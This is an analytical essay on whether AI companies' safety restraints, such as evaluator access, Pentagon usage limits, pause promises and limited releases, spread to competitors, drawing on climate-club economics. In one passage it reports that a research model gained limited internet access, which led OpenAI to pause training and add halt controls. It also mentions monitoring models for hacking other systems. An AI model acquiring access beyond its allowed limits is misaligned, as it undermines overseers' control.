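IT之家 reports that Anthropic needed to assure investors that safety problems wouldn't disrupt its planned share offering, and it devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. Altman, by contrast, told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He gave that interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so his turn towards caution can't have been a response to it.

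These shared pressures explain why both companies became more cautious in the same few weeks. They don't explain as well why Altman promised the same kind of access on the same day, so his pledge looks like a case of spread. The November pilots are less clear, because OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. If the Accord was the main reason for the pilots, Anthropic's example may have contributed only indirectly, by making it normal for governments to ask for evaluators.

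### Why competitors might follow

Amodei thinks companies go beyond public agreement like Altman's, and accept the burden of a responsible practice, because it helps them compete, especially for staff. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

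This would work even on a competitor that doesn't care about safety, as long as it wants the same recruits. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that candidates know Anthropic wants people who share its values. They may mention a practice to show they would fit in, and then give the other companies a false impression of how much the practice matters to recruits.

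The same mechanism can also encourage competitors to copy a weaker version of a practice. In a hypothetical example, a company loses recruits worth $50 million a year to a competitor that gives outside evaluators access. The company could give evaluators full access, which would cost $40 million in staff time and embarrassing findings, or run a limited pilot for $10 million. The next table shows its annual gain from each option, in millions of dollars.

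| | Cost | Value of recruits won back if they can't compare terms | Net gain | Value of recruits won back if they can | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Limited pilot | 10 | 45 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

Publishing the terms of evaluators' access gives competitors a reason to copy the whole practice, because full access is the better choice for a competitor only if recruits can compare the terms. If recruits know only that both companies have evaluators, the limited pilot is better. Apollo and Transluce both insisted on the right to describe the limits of their work, and NPR reported the gap between Altman's promise and the pilot within two days. It is still unknown whether recruits will care enough about that gap to change OpenAI's terms.

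### Does leading by example speed up the race?

A company that wants to influence the frontier has to stay close to it, which may push others to go faster. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension here" because the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over competitors, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

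Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so it can race to the top on safety, and that this leads others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. If he is right, competitors that match those standards would still be unsafe and would have less time to improve.

Suppose competitors copy Anthropic's practices, and this cuts the industry's risk by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. If competition from Anthropic also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this raises the risk by a third, it returns to 20% and the strategy has not reduced it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

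A company also has options besides leading the field or leaving it. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gains from being first instead of a close second justifies the extra speed this causes.

The two cases in this section are limited evidence on whether competitors follow a developer more readily when it is ahead. In September 2023 Anthropic's models were behind OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI still published a policy similar to Anthropic's within three months. In September 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front, and Altman responded within hours. But the second response came after a major incident at OpenAI and under much more political pressure, so its speed may not be due to Anthropic's stronger position.

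Embedded evaluators create a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If it published everything, the public could judge the risk better, but competitors might learn how to automate their own research. Evaluators who can see the evidence without publishing it avoid part of this trade-off, if readers trust them and they don't carry the information to their next client. Anthropic therefore isolates METR's embedded team from the rest of METR's staff.

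## AI restraints that competitors replaced or that were withdrawn

Anthropic had lost little business by adopting the practices that competitors copied. In the last week of February 2026, it made two decisions with more business at stake. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and competitors took over its classified work. It also withdrew its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer.

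### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and certain kinds of surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of how the arrangement broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

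On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

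Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months for agencies that depended on them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems that night. No American company had received the label before, according to *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the $18 billion or more it was reportedly on track to earn that year. Hegseth's order to contractors put much more revenue at risk, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sell to the military.

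### Did OpenAI keep the same limits?

Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the two limits Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the company presented the contract as part of an effort to bring frontier AI under democratic oversight.

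The contract, however, allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. No law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

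OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its own rules. OpenAI also runs its models only in the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It keeps control of its safety software, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, though these are easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

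In a leaked internal memo, Amodei reportedly called the protections "safety theater". That same week, the Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms that included some of the wording Anthropic had proposed. According to Bloomberg Government's source, Anthropic thought the Pentagon could still set aside the restrictions in those terms whenever it considered this necessary.

OpenAI then tightened its terms on surveillance. The original contract banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March the company published additional wording that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that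 the two sides hadn't yet signed the revision.

This change brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position, and Anthropic's refusal may have helped cause it. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Amodei, and Altman had publicly backed the limits before signing his own deal. But the new wording covers only intentional surveillance, and in July Warren asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow surveillance incidental to some other purpose.

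### The vendors that followed

Google extended its own contract to classified networks in late April. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Jerusalem Post carried a report, which Reuters couldn't verify, that the contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions.

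The table compares these terms with the ones Anthropic had before the dispute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, as revised in March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited for lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
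| How the company can enforce the limit | Only through the contract, as it can't see how the military uses Claude | Cloud-only access, its own safety software and cleared staff | No veto, and it must help adjust filters on request |

Anthropic's limits were the strictest on paper. OpenAI can better detect violations, if its account of the technical controls is right. Google's reported terms set weaker limits than Anthropic's and provide weaker means of detecting violations.

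Google and OpenAI say they share Anthropic's two red lines, but critics quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) argue that the contract language behind them isn't legally binding. If Anthropic's example led the two companies to include the limits, its restraint spread in a diluted form. But they may have wanted similar limits anyway, since the wording stays close to existing Pentagon policy.

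In February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI and xAI were also involved in the contest. Nothing ties Google's decision to Anthropic's refusal, although both came at about the same time.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Reflection hadn't released a model to the public. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", but as of July the Pentagon hadn't given Congress the contracts. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

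### How much of the work moved

The best available measure of substitution is an estimate by the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 10 September he estimated about 90% of the work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers. The military's work on Maven, Palantir's battlefield data system, had moved months earlier. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

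This 90% counts work that Anthropic was willing to do, so it isn't a leakage rate for the uses Anthropic refused. Suppose the military ran 100 classified tasks on Claude and wanted to add five that Anthropic wouldn't allow. After an ordinary refusal, a competitor might take the five while Anthropic kept the 100. In this case, competitors would have taken about 90 of the 100 by September. Whether anyone is doing the five refused tasks is not public. If OpenAI and Google hold to their stated limits, nobody is, and leakage is 0. If the Pentagon relies on the permission for all lawful uses, leakage could be as high as 1.

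Some of the permitted work would also have moved anyway, so the refusal did not cause all of the 90%. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company keeps changing. xAI had agreed to supply classified systems several days before Hegseth's deadline.

Michael's department still moved off Claude in about six months, which shows how quickly even a deeply embedded model can be replaced. Michael, who had a reason to play down the loss, said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. But one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the government platform, which doesn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison isn't evidence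 that the replacement models are worse.

Substitution also occurred outside the military. A company that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. They were worried about what the government might do to Anthropic's customers, and weren't looking for a supplier that would carry out surveillance or run weapons.

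### What the courts made of it

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that her ruling struck down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

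Part of her evidence was that the government kept trying to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. It declined to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

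Lin had found a similar complaint weak. In the 2025 incident that the government's lawyers cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't change or shut down a model once the military was running it.

The second designation remained in force in late 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court hadn't decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

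The courts' disagreement affects how to classify the case. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon had a security reason to replace Claude everywhere, and losing the permitted work was a consequence of the restraint itself. If Lin is right, most of that loss was punishment. The history favours Lin's view, because the military had used Claude for about two years with both limits in place and had given Anthropic a high-level security clearance during that time.

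Most of the work that visibly moved to competitors did so because the customer expelled the supplier. How much of the refused use moved to them is unknown. The restraint itself spread only partially at best, through OpenAI's March revision and Google's weaker wording. The carbon leakage models have no equivalent of the expulsion, since steel buyers can't order everyone else to boycott a mill that cuts its emissions.

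The punishment probably also discouraged others from copying Anthropic. A competitor that wrote the same two bans into its contract could now expect to lose more than the refused work. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Competitors and their employees supported Anthropic in ways that carried less risk for a company. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

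### The pause promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. It replaced the promise to pause with plans, published risk reports and a promise to delay under narrower conditions. A policy of that length takes more than a day to write, so the timing doesn't show that the ultimatum caused the change.

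Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping training wouldn't have helped anyone, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic makes the same argument, about risk-weighted leakage, in the policy. It also said that its thresholds were hard to measure and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

Appendix A of the policy describes how Anthropic's decisions depend on its competitors. If the company believes that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, it will delay development, but only while the lead lasts. It will also match competitors that have contained the risk. If a close competitor has weak protections, Anthropic doesn't promise to wait.

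That last case is the most likely one in a close race, and the old promise would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage there. The first condition has some support in theory, because in Armstrong's race model a leader that takes only as many precautions as its lead allows keeps the second team from overtaking. But companies keep their newest models private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has a significant lead and is therefore bound by its promise.

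Critics reply that when a developer drops a promise under competition, its rivals learn not to make one. Each developer has to guess whether the others will follow if it slows down first. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down loses 0.005 if its rival keeps racing and gains 0.025 if the rival slows down too. If the leader thinks its rival is 30% likely to follow, it can expect to gain 0.004 by slowing down first. If a broken promise lowers that estimate to 10%, it can expect to lose 0.002, so it keeps racing.

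Defenders of the change can answer that a promise the company was unlikely to keep gave competitors no real assurance. The promise may also have done harm inside Anthropic, because a company that must stop training once a model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it.

Neither side can point to a clear effect on competitors. OpenAI and Google didn't get the idea of making their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour from version 3.0, because both had done so about a year earlier. Anthropic also didn't simply abandon restraint, since it delayed pre-training its next model later in 2026 even though its policy no longer promised a pause. Losing that promise mattered mainly because competitors and the public could no longer rely on it to know in advance what Anthropic would do.

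### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

OpenAI added its clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind included one in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's earlier policy had also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor without comparable safeguards was about to pass a dangerous threshold.

| | What can trigger weaker safeguards | Conditions |
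|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | The clause sets none |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic argues that its systems add little to risks that others already pose | If it relies on this while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and protections |

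OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far standards can fall. Suppose two developers have this clause and one has weaker safeguards. The more careful developer may weaken its safeguards towards the other's, but the less careful one can't use the clause to weaken its own, because it would have to be more protective than its competitor afterwards. Standards can fall to just above those of the least careful developer, which could be very low.

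A different weakness of Google's clause is that DeepMind's adoption of some protections may depend on what other developers do. DeepMind reasons that these protections achieve little for society unless everyone adopts them. If every developer took this position, they could all wait for each other, which is the bad equilibrium of an assurance game.

All three companies assume that one more careless developer adds little risk when another is already careless. That's true if only the least careful developer matters, since a second one at the same level then adds no risk, but it adds a great deal if each can cause a disaster independently. In the earlier example with two developers, the careful one would raise the total risk from 11.8% to 19% by using its clause to match its rival.

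### Limited releases and their imitators

Developers have also held back finished models, and competitors have usually caught up within months. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. That August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

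DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, followed a similar course. In April 2022 the company opened it to a small group of users and restricted images of real people. In August the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download. OpenAI dropped its waiting list a month later, crediting improvements to its safety systems. Because users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter, r was probably above 1 for the work that moved to it.

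Both delays gave people a few months to prepare, but neither kept the capability out of general use. A limited release works best when people can use the extra time to repair what the model could damage, and little such repair was possible with fake text or images.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began using the model while the government was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court. The agencies had many substitutes for an ordinary Claude model but evidently saw fewer for Mythos.

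A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, which a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East called a counter to Anthropic's model. Reuters reported that OpenAI also released its model first to vetted security companies and researchers. This restraint was similar to Anthropic's, unlike the open releases that followed GPT-2 and DALL-E 2. OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example, though, because it must have started work on the model before the announcement, and both companies faced the same danger of helping hackers. The launch also doesn't show that GPT-5.4-Cyber could do everything Mythos could.

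By the summer, government requests had become another reason for limited releases. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, according to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*. When a competitor shows restraint after such a request, that is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced it.

### Two interruptions that could reveal leakage

*Lawfare* also describes an accidental test of what happens when a leading model disappears. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This wasn't voluntary restraint, but it is more useful for measuring leakage to competitors because Anthropic didn't choose a time when demand was already falling.

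The dates alone don't show whether customers moved to OpenAI or Google, used Anthropic's older models, or waited. Calculating a leakage rate would require weekly usage figures from several companies. Suppose the two models normally handled 100 units of work. During the withdrawal, competitors handled 35 units more than expected from their earlier growth, Anthropic's older models took on 40, and customers postponed 25. The leakage rate to competitors would be 0.35. If ten of the 35 units stayed with competitors after 1 July, the lasting loss would be ten units.

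Even good figures would have limits, because a withdrawal that customers expect to end soon, like a two-week pause, probably shifts less activity to competitors than a permanent one. A forced withdrawal also can't show whether competitors would copy a voluntary one.

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its AI development in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed with new controls. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

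Competitors' releases during those 11 days would be poor evidence of leakage. A model launched in late September had been in training for months, so its developer would almost certainly have released it anyway. Customers could also keep using the OpenAI models already on sale. As with any training pause, competitors' chip orders and hiring would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

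## Clubs that reward members and penalise outsiders

A developer that holds back alone can't make its competitors do the same, but a club can if its members accept a common limit, get some benefit in return, and penalise outsiders. Economists developed the idea for climate policy because voluntary agreements between countries had achieved little.

### Why voluntary coalitions stay small or shallow

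In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett studied treaties that countries would keep without being forced to, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such a treaty can keep many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve on their own. When cooperation would achieve much more, most countries do better by staying out.

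An invented example with ten identical countries shows why. Each unit of emissions cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because each further unit would cost it more than the benefit it receives. Coalition members also count the benefit to each other, so each member of a coalition of four cuts 4 units. If one of the four leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and the other three cut 3 each.

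| Members | Each member's cut | Total cut, all ten countries | Member's net benefit | Its net benefit if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

A fourth member would gain 1.5 by leaving, so the coalition can't grow beyond three. A coalition of three raises the total cut from 10 units to 16, while all ten countries together could cut 100.

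A less demanding treaty can keep more members. If members agree to cut only 35% of what would be best for them as a group, all ten cut 3.5 units each and none gains by leaving. The total of 35 units is about twice what the ambitious coalition of three achieves, but only about a third of the best outcome.

The countries could also agree that the treaty ends if anyone leaves. A country that left would then get 9.5 instead of 81.5, so all ten would stay if they believed the threat. But the other nine would get 41.5 each by keeping the treaty and only 9.5 each by ending it, so the tenth has good reason to doubt the threat.

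This threat may be more believable in an AI race. If one developer abandons a joint pause, the others have a selfish reason to resume, because they would otherwise fall behind. The developer that broke the pause then gains only the head start it gets before the others notice.

### Nordhaus's climate club

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club that countries would find expensive to stay out of. Each member would charge at least an agreed price for carbon, through a tax or a trading system, and keep the revenue. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, however much pollution the goods had caused.

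A tariff based on carbon content would match the harm more closely, but Nordhaus thought it would put too little pressure on outsiders. Countries produce much of their emissions through activities such as generating electricity for their own homes, which a tariff on their exports doesn't cover.

To see how a penalty affects membership in the ten-country example, suppose each member imposes a tariff on outsiders. Each tariff costs an outsider the same amount, so an outsider loses more as the club grows. The example ignores what the tariffs cost or earn the members.

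| Cost to an outsider of each member's tariff | Largest stable club | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 52 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 100 |

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, using carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived, and regions went back to the low carbon prices that suited them individually. At $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. A $50 price needed a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10% tariff failed to bring every region in. The size of the penalty therefore limits how much a club can require of its members.

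Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), compared two ways of using trade policy in a more detailed model of world trade. In one, countries add carbon charges to imports whatever their trading partners do. Even with the charges set at the best possible levels, global emissions hardly fell. In the other, countries impose penalty tariffs that a trading partner can avoid by joining the club, as Nordhaus proposed. Emissions fell much further, though how far depended on which large economies started the club.

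### Retaliation and fairness

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't respond to the club's tariffs with their own. He wanted to change international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. That change would need the consent of many of the countries the tariffs target.

Retaliation can destroy a club that would otherwise be stable. In the table's club of seven, if each of the three outsiders retaliates in kind, every member loses 6, which reduces its net benefit from 27.5 to 21.5. A member that left would get 27.5 even after paying the club's tariffs, so members leave, and each departure adds another country that retaliates. With a penalty of 3.5, a club of all ten is stable because no outsiders are left to retaliate, but a club of five is not. If outsiders may retaliate, starting with a large group is therefore safer than starting small and hoping to grow.

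A uniform carbon price also makes poor countries pay as much per tonne as rich ones that have emitted far more over the past two centuries. A small economy that depends on exports to the club may effectively have to join. Members could set a lower price for poorer countries, which would cut emissions less, or give them the tariff revenue, which would leave the club with less money.

### The European Union's charge on imports

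The closest existing policy to such a club is the EU's carbon border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the carbon price European producers pay. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and the charge began to apply in January 2026. Importers pay it by buying certificates at a price that follows the EU carbon market. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027. The charge rises in stages until 2034 as European producers lose their free permits.

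The charge falls if the exporting country has its own carbon price. Suppose making a tonne of steel causes 2 tonnes of emissions and the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne of emissions. Once the scheme is fully in force, an importer owes €160 for that steel if the producer paid no carbon price at home, or €120 if the producer paid €20 per tonne of emissions. If the producer's government raises its own price to €80, the importer owes nothing and that government collects the €160. So a country whose exports will be charged anyway has a reason to collect the money itself.

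Several countries have introduced or extended carbon pricing since the European Commission proposed the charge in 2021. Turkey, which sends roughly 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. Its officials had cited the European charge as a reason to act. China extended its national emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium that year. India is setting up a carbon market, though it opposes the charge.

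The timing and choice of industries are consistent with the charge having encouraged carbon pricing. Turkey is the most convincing case because it has so much trade at stake. However, China had planned well before 2021 to bring more industries into its system, and India has climate and energy goals of its own. Importers also haven't yet had to pay, so it is too early to see how governments respond to the full charge.

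The charge is a much weaker penalty than Nordhaus's tariff. A country that exports clothes or software to Europe loses nothing by not pricing carbon. Even so, Russia brought a complaint against it to the World Trade Organization in 2025, and India's commerce minister has threatened to retaliate.

### Who would belong to an AI club

Leading AI companies and their employees made several proposals for joint restraint between June and December 2026. The table sets them out as clubs.

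| Proposal | Who is in | What is measured | Who verifies | What members gain | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional promise (June) | Developers near the frontier that slow down | Whether development has slowed or stopped | Systems still to be built | Competitors slow down too | Nothing |
| Employees' statement (July) | Nobody yet | Still to be decided | Still to be decided | The option to slow down together | Nothing |
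| Amodei's democratic coordination (September) | Frontier companies in democracies | Safety standards and the rate of progress | Embedded evaluators | Time for safety work without losing ground to each other | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's global coordination (September) | Democracies and, if possible, authoritarian states | Not specified | Unresolved | Less pressure to race abroad | Export controls for China |
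| White House Accord (September) | Six companies | Whether each company's safety controls work | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Shared standards and no new regulation | Nothing |
| OpenAI's capability limits (November) | Any frontier developer that agrees | How well a model predicts text | Not specified | Cautious companies don't fall behind | Nothing specified |

None of these proposals penalises competitors for not joining. In Barrett's terms, they are voluntary coalitions, which tend to stay small or require little of their members.

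*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June statement that it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. "Expect" makes this weaker than a firm commitment, and the company had dropped an unconditional promise to pause four months earlier. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country, the same conditions for all, agreed rules for starting and ending the pause, and someone to settle disputes.

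A conditional commitment protects the developer who makes it from being exploited, but if it depends on every competitor, a single refusal cancels it. Suppose four of five frontier developers each promise to slow down if the other four do. If the fifth promises nothing, all five keep racing. The four could slow down together if each instead promised to do so when any three others did, but they would risk losing ground to the fifth.

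In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, appealed to all AI developers, without conditions, to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, so senior people at competing companies agree on the need for such tools. However, the statement doesn't commit their employers to anything.

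John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he would like AI companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort would work only if it was international.

Amodei's proposed sequence starts with embedded evaluators, because developers can't rely on each other's promises until someone can check them. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The steps can overlap, but Anthropic could take only the first one alone.

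### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most members and asks for the least restraint. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- **Controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems.
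- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An independent auditor or evaluator** from outside the company.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of the others.

The first two of the four layers are entirely within management, and the fourth belongs to the company's board. Only the third involves an outsider, who is not required to publish findings. A company could satisfy all four while training larger models as fast as it likes. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

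The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Members may still benefit from signing, since companies that appear to regulate themselves give Congress less reason to regulate them. But companies that didn't sign get the same benefit, so it doesn't reward membership. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also lacked sanctions, and its members polluted no less than other companies.

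The accord could still become the basis for something stronger. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text allows that governments may later turn the measures into law. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it supplies chips to the others. It could in principle refuse to supply a developer that ignored the standards, but the accord has no provision for this.

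### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a way to measure a common limit. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist.

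A model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. If it gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the typical (geometric mean) probability is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

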